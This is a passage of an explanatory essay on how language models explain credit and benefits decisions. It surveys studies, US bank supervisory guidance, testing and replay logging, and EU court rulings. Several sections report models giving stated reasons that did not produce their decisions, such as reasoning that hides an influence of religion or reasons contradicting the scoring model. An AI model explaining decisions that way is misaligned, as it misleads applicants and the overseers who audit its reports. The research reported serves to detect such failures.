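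Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction of a factor right 98% of the time, GPT-4.1 93%, Mistral Large 81%, Ministral 14B 68% and GPT-4o mini 60.5%. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026. The large gap between the best and the worst suggests that better models make fewer of these mistakes.

Across this and three other datasets, 86% of the errors in direction presented a factor in the person's favor as a reason for the bad outcome. In the German data, for example, the statistical model treated having no checking account as a good sign, but GPT-4o mini always described it as a bad one. An applicant or loan officer would have trouble noticing such an error because the false reason is more believable than the true one.

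The language models sometimes invented weaknesses. In a dataset of school students, the statistical model flagged some as likely to fail, but for a third of them, the top three factors all pointed toward passing. Two of the language models described these strengths as risks, and one explanation mentioned past "challenges" to students who had never failed a class.

These errors can affect some groups more than others. In a dataset of Saudi employees, the statistical model counted one to five years of work experience in an employee's favor, but GPT-4o mini nearly always described it as a weakness. More women than men were in that range, so its explanations gave the correct direction of the most important factor for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding the employee's sex from the language model would not solve this, because the error came from how it described years of experience.

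In a simulated law school admissions task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes added a statement that race and gender had played no part. It did this for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. These statements used up part of the word limit, so non-white applicants got less explanation of the other factors. Here, withholding race from the prompt largely solved the problem.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, audited one credit explanation. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The scoring system put the chance of default at 94%, mainly because of the size of the loan. Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, wrote a fluent explanation that never mentioned the size of the loan. It listed age, income and the purpose of the loan as factors that raised the risk, although all three had lowered it.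 Pratama and Tseng could check four of the explanation's claims about whether a factor raised or lowered the risk, and only one was correct.

The researchers stress that one case does not show how often this happens, and Phi-2 is far weaker than the models a bank would probably use today. But the prompt already contained the usual precautions: it included only the top factors and instructed the model not to add reasons of its own.

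Pratama and Tseng recommend three automatic checks on the finished text:

- Every factor it names was among those supplied.
- Every direction it gives matches the calculation.
- It mentions the most important factor.

If an explanation doesn't match the original calculation, the system should send a fixed template instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a similar system that extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the original calculation and sends corrections back for a rewrite. The lender can run such checks because it already has the calculation on file.

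The calculation also has limits. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values, with LIME, another popular way to estimate each factor's influence. The two methods agreed on eight of the top ten factors but not on their order, and the factor LIME ranked first was eleventh under SHAP. Past defaults also ranked near the bottom, because the scoring system relied on an internal loan grade that already reflected them. A letter that left out past defaults could describe the scoring system accurately and still mislead the applicant about why the lender refused the loan.

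### Inferring another model's reasons

A lender might instead show a language model the applicant's file and score, and ask it to work out the reasons for the score. The lender would then not have to calculate them, but the results are poor.

In the second part of their study, Geng and colleagues withheld the ranking. They trained two conventional models on records from LendingClub, an American online lender, to predict default from 24 factors. For each of 500 borrowers, they gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the borrower's details, the predicted risk and the actual outcome of the loan, and asked them to name the four most important factors behind the prediction.

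On average, between 6% and 23% of the factors the language models named were among the true top four. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would get about 17% right. When the prompt included two worked examples, the models' averages rose to between 18% and 52%. GPT-4-turbo, the best performer, got about half of the factors right for the simpler of the two prediction models and 38% for the more complex one.

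Newer language models might do somewhat better, but they would still have to guess. The prompt did not contain the prediction model's weights, and two prediction models can give a borrower the same score for different reasons. A human credit analyst with the same information would also have to guess. The guesses would probably be factors that usually matter in lending, so they would sound plausible in a refusal letter even if they were not the reasons for that refusal.

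### Models that explain their own decisions

When a language model makes the decision, nobody has a table of weights to compare its explanation with. Researchers have to change the model's inputs many times to estimate what influenced it.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models that predicted loan repayment, company bankruptcy and the expiry of professional licenses. They estimated whether each factor raised, lowered or did not affect a model's predictions, then asked the model the same question. On average across the three tasks, the answers matched the estimated effects 25% to 57% of the time, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Random answers would match about 33% of the time.

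AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models were responding to the names of the factors, since words such as "profit" sound positive. The researchers also asked about each factor in general, not about a particular applicant, so the models may have been repeating common beliefs about finance more than explaining a decision.

Testing the reason for a single decision is difficult because almost any edit to the input can change a language model's answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that even removing a comma can do so. If a tester corrects Reed's savings figure and the model then approves, the tester still has to rule out the possibility that any edit there would have led to approval.

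Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used a controlled experiment to test whether the reason a model gives for rejecting an option affects its choice. The "candidates" are possible answers to quiz questions based on Wikipedia, not people applying for jobs or loans. Six open models each read a question and a short profile of every option, chose one, and named a fact missing from the profile of an option they had rejected, such as the date of a film director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact to that profile and asked again. As a control, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. Rastogi also tried both sentences on an option the model had not mentioned.

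The largest run of the experiment had three parts. In the first, which had 387 questions, the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected option in 25 cases where the irrelevant sentence did not, and the opposite happened in 7 cases. The stated reason therefore seems to have had some influence, but in the other two parts the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The study's most reliable result, which was unrelated to the stated reason, came from the third part. There, an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than to the unmentioned one.

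Some of the reasons were false. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the profile already contained that fact. A benefits office would make a comparable mistake if it refused Reed for not supplying a lease that was in the file. A reviewer could catch this by reading the file, without an experiment.

These experiments can also contain measurement errors. Rastogi's software for reading the answers at first recorded the rejected option as the chosen one in 17% of the responses that could be checked. Without corrections, the study would have reported six statistically reliable effects instead of four.

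### Written reasoning as an audit trail

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a lender could keep that text as an audit trail. The text can influence the answer, but it may omit other things that also do, as Turpin and colleagues had already shown in 2023. It looks a little like the history tree in MYCIN, since it lists facts and weighs them on the way to a conclusion, but MYCIN's record came from the rules that the program had actually tried.

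*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such omissions in loan decisions. The researchers made two versions of each of up to 2,500 artificial loan applications. The versions differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. Seven models reasoned in writing and then approved or refused each version. The researchers looked for differences that changed approval rates but that the models cited as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the two versions got different decisions.

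They found at least one such factor for every model. These factors changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Two versions of Google's Gemma had approval rates 3 to 4 points higher for formally written applications. Five of the seven models favored women. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 points higher for applicants from minority religions, and it cited religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision flipped.

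In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and refused the other. Its reasoning for the refusal was that the applicant's debt was too high for their income, but when it approved the other version, it reasoned that the applicant's other strengths made the same debt acceptable. A reviewer who saw only one of these files would find a sensible financial argument and no sign that religion had mattered.

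In this study, an edit meant to change one thing may have changed others. The software that judged whether the reasoning cited a factor agreed with human reviewers 84% of the time, and most of its errors would have led the researchers to undercount omissions. The researchers also used strict statistical thresholds, so they may have missed smaller effects. An uncited influence is not always improper, but US law forbids lenders to discriminate by religion or sex.

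Training a model to reason did not seem to reduce the number of influences on loan decisions that it failed to cite. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and a related model without this training, although the influences differed.

Some evidence also supports models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model in the study, reading the model's explanation helped other models predict its behavior. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The result was similar when the predictors read the written reasoning instead of the explanation meant for users.

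These findings are compatible because written reasoning can describe most of what drives a model's decisions and still omit a factor that changes the result for a few applicants in a hundred. The reasoning is worth keeping because it may reveal a misread document or a misapplied rule, but a lender cannot use it to prove that religion played no part in a refusal.

### Loan officers also rationalize

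People also give reasons that did not produce their decisions. Rastogi cites an experiment in which researchers handed people a photograph of a face they had not chosen, as if they had chosen it. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest justified a choice they had never made. Choosing a face is very different from underwriting a loan, so the experiment cannot show how often loan officers do this, though it would be surprising if they never did.

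This reply is fair when a language model replaces a loan officer, but much weaker when it replaces a scorecard, because an examiner can recalculate a scorecard's reasons.

Language models are also easier to test than loan officers. Arcuschin and colleagues could give a model two versions of the same application without the first affecting its answer to the second, while a loan officer might remember the first version. A lender could run the same kind of test before using a model. If an applicant disputed a refusal, the lender could also rerun that person's file several times with the disputed figure changed, provided it could still replay the case.

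## Testing and replaying decisions under US bank supervision

For 15 years, US federal bank examiners relied on one document, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7, when they questioned a bank about its models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how many losses could occur at once. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) attributes part of the damage to banks' weak oversight of those models.

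In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that leaves out language models. A bank can still test a language model and keep the records needed to replay its decisions, but the bank now has to work out most of the method itself.

### What SR 11-7 asked for

Under SR 11-7, a bank had to examine a model's design, monitor its performance in use, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and have independent reviewers criticize it. The scorecard used to refuse Dana Reed a credit card shows what this involved.

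The guidance used the term "conceptual soundness" for whether the design made sense. The scorecard's developers would have to document why account age belonged in it, which past customers supplied the data, and how much changing an assumption would move the scores. Someone who had never seen the model should be able to learn from the documents how it worked and where it might fail.

Monitoring continued for as long as the bank used the model. The bank checked that the software still calculated scores as designed and that new applicants still resembled the people in the data used to build the model. It also counted overrides, the cases in which staff set the model's result aside. If loan officers often overrode the model and their decisions turned out better, the model probably needed revision.

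Outcomes analysis compared predictions with what borrowers later did. Suppose the scorecard predicted that 6% of borrowers scoring between 110 and 129 would default, and the bank made 1,000 loans to such borrowers. It would expect 60 defaults. If 90 borrowers defaulted, the gap of 30 would be strong evidence that the prediction was wrong, because chance alone would typically move the count by only seven or eight in either direction.

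This comparison works only for people who got a loan. The bank never learns whether Reed would have repaid, so a scorecard that refuses too many good applicants can still look accurate. Some lenders therefore approve a few applicants below the cutoff to see whether they repay.

The guidance used "effective challenge" to mean criticism by people who knew enough to find a model's weaknesses, had no stake in hiding them, and had enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

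If a language model read Reed's file and answered "refuse", the bank could count overrides and compare outcomes much as before. It would find conceptual soundness harder to show, because nobody can explain why the network's weights should identify people who will repay. Independent critics would also have less to examine, since commercial suppliers rarely share the weights or the training data.

### What the 2026 guidance covers

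All three agencies issued the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), on April 17, 2026. It keeps the main ideas of SR 11-7 as "sound principles" and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates.

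| System | Position under SR 26-2 | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | Outside, if no statistical, economic or financial theory lies behind its design or use | The bank's own controls |
| Scorecard | Inside, most clearly at large banks | Regulation B's conditions for scoring systems, including revalidation |
| Language model | Outside, as generative AI | The bank's own controls; an OCC framework for examiners |

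Excluding rule engines from the guidance makes some sense. A rule that refuses anyone under 18 makes no prediction, so there are no outcomes to compare it with, and ordinary software testing can show whether it works. Other rules are harder to classify. A bank may use the same if-then form to refuse anyone whose loan payments would exceed 40% of income, but if analysts chose 40% because defaults rise sharply above it, the rule has a statistical basis and arguably falls under the guidance.

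A scorecard should count as a model because its points come from a statistical analysis of past borrowers, even though adding 15, 25 and 20 is simple arithmetic, which the guidance excludes. A bank might still argue that a method with three factors is not "complex", a word the 2011 definition did not contain.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on bank safety and legal compliance. For scorecards, examiners now have only the general principles and the credit regulations.

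A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls. Other AI models remain covered, including the decision-tree models that many banks use for credit scoring.

A language model can still come to an examiner's attention through another model that uses its output. If it reads pay stubs and passes the figures to a scorecard, the scorecard falls under SR 26-2, which lists input quality among the sources of risk. An examiner would have good reason to ask how often the language model gets an applicant's income wrong.

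The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker. The article accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly and that uncertainty about compliance was slowing their careful use, but it objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. This objection seems right for credit decisions, where the questions about outcomes and independent criticism in SR 11-7, issued in 2011, make as much sense for a language model as for a scorecard.

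### Guidance without penalties

Even for scorecards, SR 26-2 is weaker than the 2011 guidance it replaced. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following it. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure, because examiners had long treated the earlier guidance as if it had the force of law.

The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) hints at this by adding the word "alone" to the statement that non-compliance will not lead to criticism.

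The backstop probably protects banks better than it protects applicants, because SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". If a system wrongly refuses Reed, the bank loses the profit on one credit card, and it could make many such mistakes before they threatened its finances. A bank that sent out false reasons for refusals could still face action for breaching credit law, even if it lost no money.

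In August 2026 the agencies also changed the rules on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal criticisms that examiners send to a bank. The OCC (2026) described its accompanying measures as a way to focus on the most significant risks and violations. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks. The senator was concerned that the policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

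### The request for information and the OCC's new framework

In April the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. That request does not seem to have appeared by mid-November. It is not in the OCC's list of bulletins up to November 13 (OCC, 2026) or its list of news releases up to September 11 (OCC, 2026).

OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of November 4, announced a framework for the agency's examiners to evaluate how banks use "super intelligence". The term comes from a recent executive order and includes what the government used to call artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and the OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026). Its 16 components include testing, human review, and documentation and auditability.

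Examiners can classify a system by the harm it could do instead of by how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, a language model that refuses loans should get much closer scrutiny than one that summarizes meetings.

The OCC's supervisory framework creates no requirements for banks, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", and a bank may adapt them to systems that give varying answers or that a supplier continuously updates. An examiner can therefore ask how a bank tests its language model, but has no federal standard for judging the answer.

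By June 2026, examiners had begun asking banks about their use of AI during routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

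### How much a test can prove

A rule engine with ten yes-or-no conditions has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of inputs. A tester can run all of them within seconds and compare the results with those a policy officer expects. If they all match, the engine will decide every later case correctly until someone changes the software.

Amounts of money have too many possible values to test them all, so the tester reads the rule and tries a case on each side of the limit.

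Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give about a million combinations, and 40 give about a trillion. For larger systems, testers can check groups of rules separately or use a solver, a program that searches the logic for any case that breaks a requirement, such as an approval for someone whose income is above the limit.

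None of this would have caught the mistake in Reed's food allowance case, which came from the entry form. A complete test also cannot show that the policy officer misread the law, because the officer supplied the expected answers.

Nobody can list every file a language model might receive, so a tester has to draw a sample. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a sample shows no errors, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with that result is about 3/n, the rate at which this chance is 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

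| Test cases, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Errors this allows in 100,000 similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Geng and colleagues asked language models to copy out a list of reasons, which is about the easiest task a lender could assign, and found one mistake in 3,000 cases. If the outputs were independent, that result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.16%, or about 160 errors in 100,000 letters.

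Testing more cases is expensive mainly because people must first determine the right decision for each one. To reach the last row of the table, a bank would need 300,000 files that people had already decided correctly.

The calculation also assumes that future files will resemble the test files. Suppose one application in 5,000 includes a funeral account and the model gets all of these wrong. A random sample of 3,000 files has a 55% chance of including none of them, so the model is more likely than not to pass without an error. It would then get about 20 of the next 100,000 applications wrong, all involving funeral accounts.

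A careful tester would write a hundred files with funeral accounts and add them to the test, which works well for unusual cases that someone has thought of. The designers of Reed's entry form had not thought of funeral accounts either. But once a reviewer finds such a fault in a rule engine, the agency can fix it and confirm that the correction works for every combination of conditions it affects. If a bank adds a sentence about funeral accounts to a prompt, the sentence may also change how the model treats other accounts, so the bank has to rerun the whole sample, and the result is still an estimate.

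Sampling is a reasonable way to measure accuracy, and the one anyone would use for loan officers or clerks. An error rate below 0.1% would probably be better than most offices could show for their staff. When a language model takes over work that people did, a sample may give a bank more evidence of accuracy than it ever had. But if the model replaces a short list of rules, which the bank could check completely, sampling gives only a partial check.

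### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A test result is also less informative if the model would answer differently next time. Operators control how randomly a model chooses words with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable next word, but the same prompt can still produce different text.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 plus 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

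A supplier's server processes many customers' requests together, and it may divide up the additions differently depending on how many requests there are. So the numbers behind Reed's answer can vary very slightly with how busy the server was. This rarely matters, but when two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues its answer from a different word.

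Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced the problem to this source in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

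The researchers then rewrote parts of the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the number of requests. All 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of their fix took 42 seconds to do work that had taken 26. A bank can accept this delay in return for repeatable answers if it runs its own copy of a model, but if it rents access, it depends on the supplier to offer the option.

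In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), Khatchadourian and Franco measured how consistently language models repeat their outputs on financial tasks. They ran five models 16 times under each set of conditions. At temperature zero, two small models, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same output every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. With 16 runs, the true figure could be between about 4% and 36%, but even 36% would be poor for an audit. When the researchers raised the temperature slightly, database queries stayed stable but answers based on retrieved documents became less consistent.

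A lender does not need a model to produce identical wording every time, since two differently worded letters can report the same refusal. It is more useful to measure the share of applications for which the decision changes between runs. A bank could estimate this by running several hundred applications ten times each and counting those that receive both approvals and refusals.

### What the log has to contain

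To replay a scorecard decision, a bank needs the applicant's values and the version of the scorecard in use that day. It needs a much longer record to replay a decision made by a language model that reads whole files and looks up information itself.

| Item | What the bank should keep | Why it matters for replay |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The complete text, including standing instructions and the lending policy | An edited sentence can change the answer |
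| Documents | The files exactly as the model received them, in order | A new scan or text conversion may read differently |
| Model | The exact version, not just the product name | Suppliers can update a model and keep its name |
| Settings | Temperature, any random seed, length limits and the amount of reasoning allowed | They affect which words the software selects |
| Serving software | The version and the type of chip | Both can affect rounding |
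| Tool results | What each database or credit bureau returned | The same search may return something else next month |
| Output | The full answer, any available reasoning and the time | The bank needs the original for comparison |
| Human changes | What the loan officer saw, edited and approved | The final decision may differ from the model's |

Tool results are easy to overlook when a bank replays a decision. Suppose the model requested Reed's credit report on March 2 and the bank replays the case in September. If the model requests the report again, it will receive the September version, in which the accounts are six months older, so the bank has to give it the stored March report instead.

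Keeping the full log creates a privacy problem, because it contains bank statements and perhaps medical letters that a scorecard would never have used. The bank could limit access to the log or delete it once the retention period ends, though after deleting it the bank could no longer investigate older complaints. The EU's AI Act requires some logging for high-risk systems, but an American bank can largely choose what its log contains.

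### When the supplier withdraws the model

Even with a complete log, a lender cannot rerun a decision if the model is no longer available. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and withdrew it from its own commercial service in October 2025, about 16 months later. Under Regulation B's 25-month rule, a lender that used the model in its last week of service would have had to keep the documents for about two years after it could no longer rerun the case.

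Rerunning the file on the supplier's newer model would not explain the original refusal. If the new model approves Reed, the old one may have made a mistake, or the two may weigh the same facts differently. If both refuse, the refusals may have different causes. A bank can keep an old scorecard indefinitely because it is a short table that the bank owns.

Banks can get around this by using an open-weight model, which they can download and store with the software that runs it, or by negotiating a contract that guarantees access to the old version for the whole retention period. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but preservation alone does not let a customer run them.

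SR 26-2 advises banks to understand how models from outside suppliers work and to keep checking their performance, even when the supplier withholds the code or data. That advice doesn't cover language models either. Separate guidance on suppliers could fill the gap, and the agencies proposed a new version in September 2026. They extended the comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). A final version could ask banks to secure notice of model changes and access to withdrawn versions.

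### What a successful replay leaves open

Suppose the bank has kept everything needed to rerun Reed's case, and the model gives the same refusal, word for word. This shows that the log is complete and that nobody altered the answer afterward, but not why the model refused. Rerunning a case on a rule engine shows again which condition failed, whereas a language model only repeats its explanation, which may be just as unfaithful as it was the first time.

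Replay is more useful when the bank reruns the file with a disputed figure changed. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, the bank can rule out server traffic as the cause of any difference in the decision.

Repeatability can also hide how close a decision was. For example, the model might refuse Reed in 11 of 20 runs if the bank allowed some randomness, but in all 20 at temperature zero with the rounding problem fixed. Reed's case would then look clear-cut, even though an applicant with the same finances and a slightly different cover letter might be approved.

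A bank reviewing a complaint about a language model's decision should do more than reproduce the original answer. It could run the file repeatedly with some randomness in the model's sampling, then again with edits that shouldn't affect the decision, such as reordering the documents. If the decision keeps changing, a loan officer should decide the case from the documents. A scorecard can also have close cases, but the score shows how close they are. For example, an applicant with 109 points missed a cutoff of 110 by one point.

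## European court rulings and the AI Act on explaining automated decisions

In the European Union, a refused applicant's right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law, which applies to both scorecards and language models. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal consequences for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organization can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least give their own view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in. Under Article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

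These articles do not make clear who must explain a refusal when a credit bureau calculates the score and a bank rejects the applicant. "Meaningful information" could also mean anything from one sentence to the full source code. The EU's Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, dealt with the first problem in 2023 and the second in 2025.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

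SCHUFA, a German company, scores people's creditworthiness for banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to delete some entries she considered wrong. The company gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

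In *Case C-634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and indicates that the term can also cover other measures that evaluate a person. The Court concluded that the term covers calculating a score. The effect on OQ, the loan applicant, was significant because, according to the German court, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

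The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty under this part of Article 15 to provide the information OQ wanted, even though it held that information. The bank might have had to provide it but generally would not have had it.

The ruling meant SCHUFA's scoring was prohibited unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied. The Court left the German judges to decide whether a section of Germany's data protection law provided an exception. They had serious doubts because that section regulated the use of scores but not their production.

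The Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If a lender treats a score as one factor among several and often lends to people with low scores, the result could be different.

### The €10 phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman identified as CK. An automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this rating, the bureau said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". A court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the bureau provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

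CK sued again, and the new court appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check the accuracy of this information, the bureau would also have to supply a list of scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers. There were clear signs that the earlier information was wrong, since it showed CK to have very good credit and the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

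In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She needed to understand the reasons for the decision to contest it properly. The explanation had to let her tell which of her data the bureau had used, and the complexity of the calculation did not excuse the bureau from explaining it.

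The explanation also had to be short and intelligible. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a description of every step of the process. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the bureau had described a different method to her from the one it used for the refusal, it had to explain the one it used.

### When an official signs the model's recommendation

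Suppose Dana Reed's food allowance existed in an EU country, and a language model read the file and recommended a refusal, which an official then signed. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that the signature would not by itself make the refusal a human decision, since the lender in that case also made the final decision to refuse OQ a loan.

A national court would probably look at how much the officials rely on the model. If they overturned 30 of 2,000 recommended refusals, they would be following it 98.5% of the time, which sounds like "almost all" cases. But careful officials would also follow it that often if 98.5% of its recommended refusals were right.

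The agency could test whether the officials or the model make the decisions by adding 50 recommendations it knows to be wrong to the officials' work and stopping any resulting letters before they go out. If the officials catch 45, they are making the decisions, but if they catch only 5, the model is. The Court has not prescribed such a test or set a percentage, but the result would be better evidence than a policy stating that officials decide, because people often miss mistakes in machine output.

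An office that rents its model from a supplier could also recreate the gap that worried the Court. The office would not know how the model weighed Reed's file, and the supplier might not know either, whereas SCHUFA knew its factors but kept them secret.

Article 22 forbids automated decisions based on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. A rule engine without a field for health cannot use such data. If the office gives a language model a whole file that includes a medical letter, the office may have to show that the letter did not influence a refusal. It would be safer to remove the letter first.

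If officials review each case properly, Article 22 does not apply, and Reed may have no right under Article 15 to information about the model's logic. The reasons for the refusal should then be the official's own.

### What the office could truthfully tell Reed

If the recommendation does count as the decision, the office has to explain the procedure and principles behind it. It could say that it gave the model the policy and Reed's documents, that the model recommended a refusal, and that an official signed. That would be true, but every refused applicant would get the same description, and the Court also requires an explanation of the result.

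The office could instead send the reasons that the model wrote. These would be specific to Reed, but they might not reflect how the model reached its decision. Reed would also find a false explanation harder to spot than CK did, because the information CK received contradicted the refusal, whereas a language model usually writes reasons that fit its decision.

The most promising option is to rerun the file with a different savings figure, which follows the Court's suggestion about different data. If the model consistently refuses at €3,400 and approves at €2,400, the office can truthfully tell Reed that it counted €3,400 in savings and that €2,400 would have led to an approval. Reed would then know which figure the office had used and could point out the funeral account.

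This explanation could still leave out other influences, and it describes how the model behaves without identifying a principle the model applied. A court might accept it anyway, but no ruling has yet settled whether such an explanation is sufficient for language models.

### The objection about secrecy and cost

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both relied on trade secrecy. Their concern was reasonable, since a competitor with the full list of factors and weights could copy a scorecard without paying for the research behind it.

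In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant can see. An Austrian law generally denied access if it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

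The burden on companies is limited because they do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm to the applicant. But the law firm A&O Shearman, in *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, expects further questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and more work for the authorities. This concern is fair, since CK won her first case in October 2019 and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the bureau had to tell her about a €10 phone contract.

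This procedure works best when a company is withholding an explanation it has. A court could not get that explanation from a language model's weights, so an expert would need a working copy of the model and the original prompt to run tests like the one on Reed's savings.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. In credit, insurance and benefits, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The list of high-risk uses includes systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2026). It also includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and decisions by public authorities on eligibility for essential benefits.

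A language model that does any of this work is therefore likely to be high-risk under the AI Act. Simple rule engines may fall outside the Act, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The boundary is not entirely clear, though, because the 2026 amendments include "expert and knowledge-based systems" in a list of AI technologies. An EU agency that replaces a simple rule engine with a language model could take on legal duties it did not have before. American banking guidance, by contrast, covers scorecards but leaves out language models.

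Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system used only for managing insurance claims would not be high-risk, according to the law firm William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services*. A model that prices health insurance would be high-risk, but one that only helps decide whether the insurer pays for an operation might not be.

The AI Act exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions from its high-risk rules. The European Commission's guidelines interpret this exception narrowly, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*. A bank could not avoid the rules by having one model read pay stubs, another summarize the file and a third recommend a decision. Calling a system "assistive" does not automatically exempt it either, as BRCC notes in *When does AI become “high-risk”?*. Latvia's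 central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidelines as a draft in August 2026.

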